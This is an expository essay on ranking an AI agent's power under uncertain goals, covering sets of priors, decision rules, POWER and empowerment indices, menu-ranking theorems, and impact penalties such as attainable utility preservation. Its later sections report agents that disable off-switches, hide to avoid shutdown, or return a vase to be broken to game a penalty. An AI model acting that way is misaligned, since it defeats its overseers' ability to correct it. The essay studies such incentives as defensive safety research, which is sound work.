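Interval dominance is flawed because it compares the options' separate ranges, not their scores under each prior, so it can't rank removal first even when removal scores higher under every prior. With the wider set, boost is better under the worst-case rule because its lowest score is 0.315, compared with 0.296 for removal. Removal is better under minimax regret because it falls short of boost by at most 0.019, while boost can fall short of removal by 0.058. If randomising is allowed, picking removal with probability 3/4 reduces the largest expected shortfall to 0.014.

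Troffaes points out that maximality, which Walley favoured, and E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, agree whenever there are only two options. With more options they can differ. Suppose there are four candidates, and the observer knows that the agent likes either one or three of them, but not which is more likely. The agent can again be in the removal, shortlist or boost position. The shortlist position gives two chosen candidates a 40% chance each and the other two 10% each.

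| Position | Agent likes one | Agent likes three | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| Shortlist | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Boost | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.167 |

Boost has the highest average if the agent is more likely to like one candidate than three, and removal does if three is more likely. The shortlist never has the highest average, so E-admissibility drops it. Maximality keeps it, because neither of the other positions beats it under every prior. Yet tossing a coin between removal and boost beats the shortlist in both cases, with an average of 0.417 if the agent likes one candidate and 0.917 if it likes three.

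Troffaes illustrates the same problem for maximality with a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way a coin lands. Maximality permits this bet, even though choosing at random between two other bets, with suitable probabilities, pays 2.40 on average for either result. E-admissibility avoids the problem because it permits an option only if some prior ranks it first, and no mixture of the other options can do better under that prior.

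The other rules also differ on the shortlist. Interval dominance keeps all three positions, and the worst-case rule selects boost. Minimax regret selects the shortlist, the only position that E-admissibility excludes. If the chooser may toss the coin, minimax regret selects the toss instead, because its largest shortfall is only 0.083.

Maximality is the natural rule for ranking power cautiously, because it drops a position only when another ranks above it under every prior. The worst-case rule ranks every pair of positions, but it uses the lowest POWER across the priors as another scalar index. Minimax regret also ranks every pair, but its ranking depends on which other positions are included, so adding a third position can reverse the order of two others.

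The philosopher Adam Elga objects that rules for credal sets can let people pass up a sure gain. For a case with positions, suppose someone is placing two agents that either both like one of three candidates or both like two. The first offer is to move one agent from boost to removal, which gains 0.2 if the agents like two candidates and loses 0.1 if they like one. The second offer is to move the other agent from removal to boost, with an additional 1% chance of choosing the new employee outright. This loses 0.198 if they like two and gains 0.104 if they like one. If the chooser has no idea which is more likely, maximality permits refusing each offer, even though accepting both gains at least 0.002 in either case.

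Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hasn't shown that every such rule permits refusing both offers, and Elga has since acknowledged that some forbid it. Maximality also forbids it if the chooser knows about both offers in advance and compares whole plans. The rule is less helpful if the chooser learns about the second offer only after refusing the first.

### Decision processes with uncertain rewards

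We can find the range of POWER over a set of priors without checking every prior. If the set consists of a few priors and all their mixtures, we only need to calculate POWER under those few, because a mixture can't give a value outside their range. The same is true of the difference in POWER between two positions. If the set is instead defined by limits on the probabilities of a finite list of goals, such as "this goal has a probability of at most 10%", we can find the highest and lowest POWER by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under limits of this kind.

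Comparing prior by prior takes more computation than comparing separate ranges. For n options, Troffaes counts n² − n calculations for maximality and 2n for interval dominance, and suggests using interval dominance first to discard some options. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado tested this on randomly generated problems in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019), and it helped only one of three algorithms. Their new algorithm was the fastest, and did better without the interval dominance step.

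Regan and Boutilier (2012) study a similar problem in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Because people find it hard to assign an exact reward to every state and action, they replace the reward function with a set of feasible ones, such as all those that keep each reward between a lower and an upper limit. They put no probabilities on this set, so it corresponds to considering every prior over the feasible goals.

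Regan and Boutilier then look for a policy with minimax regret. A policy's regret for a reward function is the best attainable value minus the value the policy achieves. Its maximum regret is the largest regret over the feasible set, and the minimax-regret policy makes this as small as possible. If a policy's maximum regret is 5, no other policy can do more than 5 better, whichever feasible reward function is right. They prefer this to maximising the worst-case value because that leads to very cautious policies. With regret, a low value counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better for the same reward function.

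The method builds a list of difficult reward functions. It finds the best policy against the current list, then searches the whole feasible set for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is greater than the policy's regret under every reward function on the list, the method adds the new function and repeats both steps. This usually takes few rounds, but each search can be slow because it requires a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action.

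Minimax regret, however, measures how much an agent loses by choosing a policy before knowing its goal, not how much power it has. Attainable value assumes the agent knows its goal. An agent with no influence on a committee has no regret, because no other policy would have done better. An agent in the boost position has more influence but also more regret. With three candidates, if it knows only that there is a single favourite, it can do no better than boost one at random. The favourite then has a 1/3 chance instead of 3/5, so the regret is about 0.27.

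Part of the method does carry over. A *nondominated* policy is one that is strictly better than every other policy for some feasible reward function. Nondominated policies are like the useful patterns in the theorems by Turner and colleagues, except that only feasible rewards count. Once we have found all the nondominated policies from a position, we can calculate the position's attainable value for any feasible goal by scoring each policy on that goal and taking the highest score.

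We can also rank two positions for every feasible goal at once. Suppose linear constraints define the feasible rewards, and we want to know whether position s ever does worse than position s′. For each nondominated policy from s′, we solve a linear program to find the feasible goal that gives this policy its largest lead over the best value attainable from s. If no policy has a positive lead, s ranks at least as high as s′ for every feasible goal.

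This is difficult because there may be a great many nondominated policies. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) found that a small subset can closely approximate minimax regret. Using a subset is riskier for ranking positions, because an omitted policy might reverse the ranking. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier report that the full set is usually so large that it undermines the method, and they add and remove policies as the user supplies more information about the rewards.

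Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, find the full set of nondominated policies faster than Regan and Boutilier, by orders of magnitude in their experiments. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region of the feasible rewards, and their algorithm moves from region to region until it has visited them all. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, which the algorithm doesn't reduce. They also note that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

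More recent work often uses a finite list of decision processes instead of a continuous set of rewards. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses samples that cover the possibilities and does not need their probabilities. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also uses a finite list, in which the processes can differ in their rewards, transitions and starting points. Power is easy to compare over a finite list of goals because we can calculate both attainable values for each goal, but the result may not hold for goals we left off the list.

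### Is a set of priors any less arbitrary?

An observer who can't justify setting q at exactly 0.5 may find it no easier to justify limits of exactly 0.4 and 0.6. We could consider several sets of priors instead of one, but then we would have to choose those sets. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that we should stop at a single probability. Giving each prior in the set a weight also produces a single prior, which is the weighted average of the set.

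The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. A model of the tides must include the moon but can leave out Venus. Similarly, using a set of priors may be worthwhile when a single prior would hide an important disagreement, even if the set's limits are only approximate.

The exact limits of a set also tend to matter less than the exact value of a single prior. Removal ranks higher for any set of values of q above 1/3, whether the set runs from 0.4 to 0.6 or from 0.35 to 0.9. Widening a set can leave a pair unranked, but it can't reverse the ranking. Two observers whose sets share at least one prior can never rank a pair in opposite directions, because that prior would have to favour both positions. Observers who each use a single prior can reach opposite rankings even if their priors are as close as q = 0.33 and q = 0.34. Sets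 with no prior in common can also give opposite rankings. For example, values from 0.1 to 0.3 favour boost, while values from 0.4 to 0.6 favour removal.

We can also report where the ranking changes and let the reader set the limits. Regan and Boutilier reduce their feasible set by asking the user questions, such as whether a reward is at least some amount, and choose questions likely to reduce regret. To rank removal and boost, we only need to ask whether q is above 1/3.

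Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ordering the priors by reliability and using only those above a threshold. The threshold is another choice, but we can report the rankings at several thresholds. Raising the threshold leaves fewer priors, which can add rankings but never reverses one.

These replies work well when the priors differ in a single number. But besides limiting q, we assumed that the candidates are good independently of one another. Suppose the agent likes exactly one candidate with probability 3/4, with each candidate equally likely to be the one, and likes all three with probability 1/4. Each candidate is then good with probability 1/2, and boost leads by 0.700 to 0.625. If the agent instead likes exactly two with probability 3/4 and none with probability 1/4, each candidate is still good with probability 1/2, but removal leads by 0.75 to 0.60. So even an observer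 who knows q exactly can't rank boost and removal without knowing how the agent's likes depend on one another.

Including every prior would avoid these choices, but the observer could then learn almost nothing from evidence. Suppose the agent likes either one candidate or two, and the observer's set includes every probability from 0 to 1 that the agent likes two. Evidence that the agent is easy to please raises every probability between 0 and 1 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and the updated probabilities still fill the whole range. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, but pointed out that slightly narrower sets can lead to reasonable conclusions.

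For example, suppose the probability that the agent likes two candidates ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the set. The observer then learns something five times as likely if the agent likes two candidates as if it likes one, and the range becomes 0.36 to 0.98. Removal leads whenever the probability is above 1/3, so it now ranks higher across the whole range. A starting range of 0.01 to 0.99 would have required evidence with a ratio of about 50 instead of five.

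## What does a single number provide, and what does it cost to do without one?

A cautious observer may need a lot of evidence before they can rank removal and boost, and somebody may have to place the agent before that evidence arrives. A scalar index such as POWER avoids this wait because it ranks every pair of positions.

An index also gives the size of each difference in power, which matters when power isn't the only aim. Suppose a designer could finish a hiring process a day sooner by moving the agent from the removal position to the boost position. Under independent uniform values, the move lowers the agent's average attainable value from 0.625 to 0.600. A designer who values a day at 0.03 should make the move, since the loss is only 0.025. With only an ordering, the designer would know that the agent loses power but couldn't weigh that loss against the day saved.

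Averages are also easy to estimate. If each of three candidates is good with probability 1/2, independently of the others, removal's average lead over boost is 0.0375. If we draw 1,000 goals at random and score both positions on each, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 0.004, so we will almost certainly rank the two positions correctly. Sampling can't confirm a ranking that must hold for every goal, since the next goal drawn might be an exception.

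We can also use a number to track power over time. Oberman requires a measure of power to yield a single figure for how much a person has lost, and rejects an ordering by inclusion alone because it is only partial. His index is what the person could have attained without an AI adviser minus what they can expect to attain now. He avoids a prior by scoring both amounts with the person's original utility function. In his simplest example, the person does a valuable task in every round when left alone, and the adviser recommends an easy but worthless one. If the person follows the advice 30% of the time, the guaranteed loss is 0.3 per round.

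However, we can sometimes put an upper limit on a loss without an index. Oberman also proves that, for every utility function with rewards between 0 and 1, the guaranteed value falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)² if a fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 5, half of the largest total reward the person could earn. This limit doesn't require averaging over goals, but we can't tell from it how much a particular person loses.

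### What each index takes for granted

People who calculate POWER tend to choose a convenient prior. In one set of experiments, an agent moved between the cells of small grids and mazes, and the experimenters drew each cell's reward independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, where the agent could choose among several cells for its next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it was highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze that were not very far from any other cell. The experimenters used the same reward distribution throughout, so their results show how the ranking depends on the discount factor but not on the prior.

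We can try other priors by hand on a three-by-three grid where the agent can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right. Suppose it has one favourite cell, equally likely to be any of the nine. At γ = 0.5, the centre has a POWER of 0.78, the middle of a side 0.67 and a corner 0.57. If the agent instead wants to avoid one cell and likes the others equally, every cell has a POWER of 1, because the agent can always reach a good cell at the next step and stay there. An observer would rank a particular corner above the centre only if they suspected, with a probability above 29% at γ = 0.5 or 40% at γ = 0.99, that the agent wants that corner specifically. The centre's lead over the corner is fairly robust, which we couldn't have learned from the uniform prior alone.

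Empowerment, the goal-free measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is defined more generally as the number of bits an observer could learn about the agent's action by seeing the result, when the agent varies its actions to maximize that number. In the removal position, seeing who was hired rules out one of the agent's three possible choices, since it can't have removed that candidate. The observer therefore learns log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits. In the boost position, the winner is probably, but not certainly, the candidate the agent boosted, and the observer learns 0.214 bits. Someone who uses empowerment must choose the number of steps and what counts as a result, and must accept information as the measure of control.

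Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals again. They want an AI system that increases the power of the people around it without guessing what those people want. Their measure of one person's power is

log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of V^ζ

where V is the probability that the person achieves the goal and ζ is a number above 1, which they set to 2 in their experiment. Each goal is a set of states the person might want to reach. The set of possible goals must be wide enough that every course of events achieves at least one, and the final states divided into groups are one example. Someone who can choose freely among k goals has log₂ k bits of power.

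V also allows for human error, so more options can mean less power. If a person picks the best of k actions imperfectly, with a rationality parameter β, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the ideal number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3, this is about 19 options if the exponent ζ is 2, but nine or ten if ζ is 3. The choice of exponent therefore affects how many options the system offers.

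The table applies all three indices to removal and boost. For Heitzig and Potham's measure, it assumes a fully rational person and one goal for each candidate.

| Index | What we have to choose | Removal | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | A prior (here independent uniform values) | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Empowerment | A horizon, a list of results and a measure of information | 0.585 bits | 0.214 bits |
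| Heitzig and Potham's measure | A set of goals and an exponent (here 2) | −0.415 bits | 0.111 bits |

Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks boost first because each of its goals is to get one particular candidate hired. Scores can be negative because the person has so little control. The three scales differ, so we can't compare gap sizes across rows, but each row gives a definite answer, and the answers differ.

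Heitzig and Potham then combine people's scores, which shows how precisely an index can express trade-offs. Their formula gives more weight to people with little power. With their parameters, no gain to someone who already has a choice between two options can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two. Taking one option from someone who has many can be offset by giving two more to another person with the same number, or five more to a person with twice as many.

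They tested the approach in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal and received no other reward. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. An index has an advantage here because a learning algorithm needs a number to increase. But the gridworld was an easy test of their particular formula. A person can ignore an open door, so apart from the robot's own position, inclusion already ranks the unlocked grid above the locked one. Any sensible index would reward the same behaviour.

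Heitzig and Potham themselves hesitate to trust the number completely. Their robot favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, partly because the metric might miss subtle aspects of power that full maximisation would drive to undesirable extremes.

### From a complete ranking to a weighting of goals

Economists studying a different question found that it is hard to rank every pair without weighing goals against one another, as defenders of scalar indices might hope to do. In 1979, David Kreps asked how people rank menus from which they will choose later. Someone booking a restaurant months ahead may prefer a menu with fish and steak to one with only fish or only steak, because they can't be sure which they will want. Kreps showed that under mild conditions, people who value flexibility in this way rank menus as if they had a list of possible future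 tastes, scored each menu by its best dish for each taste, and added up the scores.

A position is like a menu whose dishes are the lotteries in its feasible set. Each taste corresponds to a goal, and the menu's score for that taste is the position's attainable value for that goal. Kreps's formula therefore ranks positions by average attainable value under some weighting of goals.

However, Kreps's result doesn't identify the weighting. Suppose we rank menus drawn from three riskless outcomes by how many outcomes they contain. We get this ranking if the agent has a single favourite, equally likely to be any of the three, but also if the agent values the outcomes at 1, 1/2 and 0 in a random order. So ranking menus by counting riskless options doesn't commit us to either view of the agent's goals.

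Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini removed most of this ambiguity in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) by allowing menus of lotteries. Removal and boost show why lotteries help. Boost scores higher (0.6 to 0.5) if the agent has a single favourite, but removal scores higher (0.75 to 0.7) if the agent values the candidates at 1, 1/2 and 0. A complete ranking must also order this pair, and the order it gives rules out one of the two weightings.

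Their theorem about averages needed a correction, because one of the original conditions was too weak. The version that applies to power comes from Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in a corrigendum to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. Suppose a ranking of menus meets five conditions:

- It compares every pair, consistently.
- It doesn't rank all menus equally.
- It is continuous, so a strict ranking survives small enough changes to the menus.
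- A menu never ranks below another that it contains.
- If x ranks above y, then x mixed with any third menu z ranks above y mixed with z in the same proportion.

The last condition is called *independence*. We can think of the mixture as a coin toss that gives the agent x or z. The ranking meets all five conditions exactly when it matches a ranking by weighted attainable value for some positive weighting of goals.

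The proof describes each position by a list of its attainable values, one for each goal. Mixing two positions by a coin flip mixes their lists, because an agent that knows its goal takes the best available lottery however the coin lands. Independence then requires the ranking to treat mixtures of lists as expected utility theory treats mixtures of outcomes, so a position's score must be a weighted sum of the values on its list. Since a larger menu never ranks lower, none of the weights can be negative.

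A weight combines how likely a goal is with how much we count a gain for that goal. If we double all the values in one goal and halve its weight, the ranking stays the same, and Dekel and colleagues point out that their result doesn't directly identify probabilities. If we first put every goal on a scale from 0 to 1, the ranking determines the relative weights. Someone who has ranked every pair in this way has therefore chosen a weighting, even if they never thought about priors.

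### Can an index avoid being an average?

We can keep a complete ranking without averaging only if we give up one of the other conditions. Dekel and colleagues also study weaker conditions, which allow a menu's score to be its worst attainable value across all goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure violates independence, and so does empowerment.

Suppose one committee always hires Ann and another always hires Ben. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives both 0 bits. Now suppose each committee tosses a coin to decide whether to follow its usual procedure or hire Ann regardless. The first committee still always hires Ann, so its score stays at 0. The second now hires Ann or Ben with probability 1/2 each, so the sum of the squared probabilities is 1/2 and the score falls to −1 bit. The two positions ranked equally before the coin toss and now differ by 1 bit, although the agent has no influence in any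 of these cases. Permuted inclusion also fails in this example, since it ranks the original committees equally but can't compare them after the coin toss.

Empowerment scores all four of these committees at 0, but it fails elsewhere. A committee that always hires Ann and a committee that draws lots both have zero empowerment. If we give the agent a 1/2 chance of choosing the new employee itself, the first committee rises to 0.585 bits and the second to 0.333. If the first committee hires Ben, an observer knows that the agent chose him, but the second might have hired him by chance. It is sensible to distinguish how visible the agent's influence is, but the agent has the same influence in both cases.

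Heitzig and Potham reject simply adding the probabilities because they want a choice between two certain outcomes to count as more power than a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose that in one position an agent can choose Ann or Ben, and in another it can choose between a coin toss for Ann or Ben and a coin toss for Cal or Dee. If each of the four candidates is equally likely to be the agent's only favourite, its average chance of getting that favourite is 1/2 in both positions. Squaring the probabilities before adding them favours the certain choice by 2 to 1.

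We can get the same verdict by changing the prior instead. If the agent likes two of the four candidates, and every pair is equally likely, it averages 5/6 with the certain choice and 2/3 with the coin tosses. A preference for reliability may therefore be a reason to include agents that would be happy with any of several outcomes, but it isn't a decisive reason to give up independence.

### Giving up completeness instead

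We could instead keep independence and leave some pairs unranked, which means giving up completeness. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and that he found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

In related models, dropping completeness replaces a single weighting with a set. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty, in which each action yields a lottery that depends on the state of the world. The result is a convex set of expected-utility functions whose probabilities and utilities can both vary. *Subjective States Without the Completeness Axiom* (2020) studies the same question for subjective states, which are the possible future tastes in the work of Kreps and of Dekel and colleagues.

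The lists of attainable values suggest why menus should behave in the same way. When one position ranks at least as high as another, subtracting the second position's list from the first's gives a difference that counts as an improvement. Under independence, adding or rescaling improvements gives further improvements, so they form a convex cone. If the ranking is suitably continuous, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a set of weightings such that a difference is an improvement exactly when its weighted total is non-negative under all of them.

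These sets of weightings work like the sets of priors, with inclusion at one extreme and a complete ranking at the other. People who defend a scalar average and people who defend a cautious ranking can therefore accept the same conditions, except for completeness, and disagree only about how many weightings to keep.

Using a set of weightings has an odd consequence of its own. If an agent likes either one or three of four candidates, every weighting in the set ranks a coin toss between removal and boost above the shortlist position, but the weightings don't all rank removal above the shortlist, nor do they all rank boost above it. Some philosophers object that nobody should prefer a gamble when they prefer none of its results. Whoever places the agent will get one of those results and won't be able to say that it beats the shortlist. The objection has some force, but accepting it means giving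 up independence or refusing an improvement that every weighting supports.

### Silence in prediction and in action

Tarsney considers unranked pairs a limit on prediction, since his Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking can predict choices under every symmetric prior. A scalar index always gives a prediction, but often not a good one, even with the right prior. If each of the three candidates is good with probability 1/2, POWER ranks removal first. But as many goals favour boost as favour removal, so using POWER to predict the agent's choice is no better than tossing a coin.

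If we know the prior, we can calculate how often agents choose each position, so we don't need POWER to predict their choices. If we don't know the prior, a POWER score only hides that we don't know it. So for prediction, we lose little by not giving a score, although we would predict better if we learned more about the agent's goals.

Having no ranking is more of a problem for someone who has to act. In the fable of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Amartya Sen used the fable to distinguish an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. When the donkey can't compare the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and eating either is better than starving. Under the maximality rule, someone who can't rank removal and boost may likewise choose either.

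They then need another reason to choose between the two, such as cost or speed. This isn't always a disadvantage, because the choice rests openly on that reason instead of on a difference in the third decimal place of POWER. But people who use different reasons will make different choices, and an organisation that wants its staff to treat similar cases alike may prefer a fixed index for its consistency alone.

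### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

A stronger objection is that someone whose ranking has gaps can make a series of trades that each look harmless and end up clearly worse off. Philosophers call such a series a *money pump*.

Suppose a chooser is placing an agent that likes either one or two of three candidates, and the chooser has no idea which is more likely. The agent starts in the boost position. A trader offers to move it to the removal position, with an added 1% chance that the agent's least favourite candidate gets the job outright. The two positions are incomparable, so the chooser may accept. The trader then offers to move the agent back to the boost position, with a further 1% risk, and the chooser may accept again.

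The agent is now back in the boost position with nearly a 2% chance of the worst result. The trader can continue, because each offer is better for one kind of agent and worse for the other. After 100 trades, the agent has only 37% of its original chance of success. That chance has fallen from 0.6 to 0.22 for an agent that likes one candidate, and from 0.8 to 0.29 for an agent that likes two. A chooser with a single prior would have refused the first or second trade.

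The usual reply is that the ranking allows these trades but doesn't require them. The chooser can avoid the loss by keeping the current position unless an offer is better under every prior. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule like this in the 1980s for people who hold a set of probabilities. But under such a rule, two people with the same opinions may end up in different positions only because they started in different ones. The chooser would also refuse both offers in Elga's example, although accepting both would guarantee a gain.

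Another solution is to remember past trades and refuse any position that ranks below one already given up. The chooser can then move from boost to removal, but must refuse to return to boost at a higher risk, because the original boost position was better for either kind of agent. This refusal stops the trader from going further. The chooser's behaviour now matches that of someone who had settled on a prior that favours removal. Critics may fairly say that the chooser has completed the ranking for this pair by an arbitrary choice. But choosing between options that the ranking doesn't order doesn't require the chooser to claim that the chosen one gives more power, or to treat it as better in future decisions.

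A rule that compares every pair of options can still allow a money pump. For an agent whose single favourite is equally likely to be any of the three candidates, committees D, E and F form a Condorcet cycle. A chooser who always moves the agent to the committee that is more likely to be better would accept a small extra risk for each move from D to E, from E to F, and from F back to D. This pump is worse than the previous one because the rule requires each trade. POWER avoids it by ranking the three committees equally, so its protection comes from transitivity as much as from completeness.

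Some writers argue more broadly that training will remove any pattern of choice that leads AI systems to sure losses, so sufficiently optimised agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility. Tarsney assumes expected utility in his model but is sceptical of this argument. In any case, the argument concerns an agent's preferences about outcomes, while the rankings here compare positions when nobody has specified the goal. An agent that knows its goal can rank removal and boost. Only someone who chooses on the agent's behalf and cares about nothing but its power is vulnerable to the trader's offers.

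### What economists do about inequality

Economists face the same choice when they measure inequality. A *Lorenz curve* shows what share of total income the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. If one country's curve is never below another's and is somewhere above it, its income is more equally distributed. If the curves cross, the two countries can't be ranked by this test.

This is majorization again, with income shares in place of probabilities. If three people share an income in removal's proportions, the poorest gets nothing. Under boost's proportions, the poorest gets a fifth, but the richest gets a larger share than under removal. The curves cross, so to rank the two we have to decide whether to care more about the poorest or the richest.

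For positions that offer every arrangement of one lottery, the three indices of power become measures of inequality. POWER under independent uniform values ranks these positions in the same order as the Gini coefficient. With three outcomes, the coefficient equals 4/3 × (2 × POWER − 1), which is 0.33 for removal and 0.27 for boost. Empowerment is the Theil index, which measures how far a distribution of income is from an equal split. Heitzig and Potham's measure, with one goal for each outcome and a fully rational person, depends only on the share of the richest. A more unequal lottery gives the agent more power because it can assign the largest probability to whichever outcome it prefers.

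In 1970 Anthony Atkinson proved that when two countries have the same average income, the Lorenz test ranks one at least as high as the other exactly when every welfare function in a wide class does. Each of these functions adds up people's welfare and gives less weight to an extra dollar the richer its recipient is. Atkinson then compared a dozen countries and found that the Lorenz curves crossed for most pairs, so the test could not rank them. He therefore proposed an index with an adjustable parameter for how much we dislike inequality, so that readers could see how the ranking changed with that choice.

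Sen was willing to leave more pairs unranked. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he argued that the idea of inequality may itself be incomplete, so a measure that ranks every pair of distributions can imply more precision than the idea has. He suggested taking several reasonable measures and asserting only the rankings they all share. Governments still publish Gini coefficients because people want to know whether inequality rose last year and by how much.

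We can apply Sen's proposal to the three indices of power. They don't all rank removal and boost the same way, so we leave that pair unranked. All three rank the strong committee above the fixed one, a pair that inclusion left unranked. This agreement depends on which indices we choose, however, and all three treat the candidates alike. If we added an index that measures only how well an agent can keep Ann out, the two committees would be unranked again.

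## Can a partial ordering be used to limit an agent's power?

An *impact penalty* is a deduction from an agent's reward when its action changes what it could achieve afterwards. The designer calculates it at each step by comparing the position the action leads to with the one the agent would reach by doing nothing. The penalties that researchers have tested are averages of the differences over a list of goals, so they depend on the list and its weights, as any scalar index does. A partial ordering needs no weights, but the designer then has to decide how large the penalty should be when the two positions are unranked.

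### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers often specify the wrong reward function. They can correct it after seeing the agent misbehave, but that won't undo the damage if the agent has already broken expensive equipment. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

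Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted total the agent could earn if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that function. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent learns to maximise

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

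where R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off unless it hides. Hiding would leave it better able to pursue nearly every auxiliary goal than being switched off would. A penalty on losses alone would not count this gain, so the agent would be harder to correct.

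Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with one thing to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They drew 30 auxiliary functions from the independent uniform prior, which gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. In the crate world, five random functions were enough to make the agent avoid the corner, although none of them was specifically about crates.

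The version that learned by trial and error failed in the off-switch world, where shutdown comes two steps after the start. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it now seems to gain very little. For a goal that rewards staying on, the measured gain is 1, while the gain over being shut down is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor used, γ = 0.996. Versions that plan ahead with a model of the world can measure the larger gain by comparing outcomes after the agent does nothing for several more steps.

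The weight λ also has an upper limit in these worlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the total it is divided by. The agent therefore gets 1 − λ for finishing its task, and never finishes if λ is above 1.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use states as goals. If s is the agent's current state and s′ is the state we compare it with, the penalty is

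(1/number of states) × Σₓ max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

Here Reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. With discounting, it is the highest expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps taken to reach x. Without discounting, it is the highest probability of ever reaching x. The penalty counts only losses of reachability.

AUP and relative reachability both require us to choose a list of goals, a weight for each goal, and a function that turns the change in attainable value into a penalty. The weights act as a prior over the goals. Krakovna and colleagues give every state the same weight, but they note that people care about reaching some states much more than others and suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

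Their experiments also show that the choice of comparison state affects the agent's behavior. When they compared the agent's current state with its starting state, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating the dish would have made some states unreachable. When they compared the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be broken. Comparing each action with a single step of inaction avoided both problems, provided the penalty also accounted for delayed effects.

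In another test, the penalty was measured against what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Agents penalised only for losses disabled an off-switch, while those penalised for change in either direction left it alone, so a penalty designed to protect vases doesn't necessarily discourage an agent from gaining power.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version of the idea, which gives the agent a bonus for staying able to complete an unknown future task, drawn uniformly from all possible goal states. To discourage the agent from interfering with the sushi, the bonus counts a task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable by default. In deterministic worlds, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. With ten sampled tasks, the exact version avoided side effects in three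 gridworlds and left the sushi alone in a fourth.

### One auxiliary goal in a larger world

These gridworlds have dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life that scores agents on both reward and side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife levels with billions of states, where the agent should leave patterns of green cells undisturbed.

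The experiment used only one auxiliary goal. After 100,000 steps of random exploration, a network learned to compress each screen into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network then learned the attainable values over a million steps. Finally, the agent trained with the penalty and was compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without one.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
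|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because attainable values are strongly correlated across goals, so destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve. But they were surprised that lists of four or eight goals gave poor results, and they couldn't fully explain why. Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

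If values are strongly correlated across goals, a short list of goals may give a good estimate of the average. A short list is less useful for a partial ordering, because two positions can become incomparable if a single goal reverses their order.

### Penalties in recent work

Newer systems use the same ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares each action with one step of inaction and penalises only negative effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's sum of absolute changes but allows any numerical scores in place of attainable values. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use to meet a target rate of bad outcomes.

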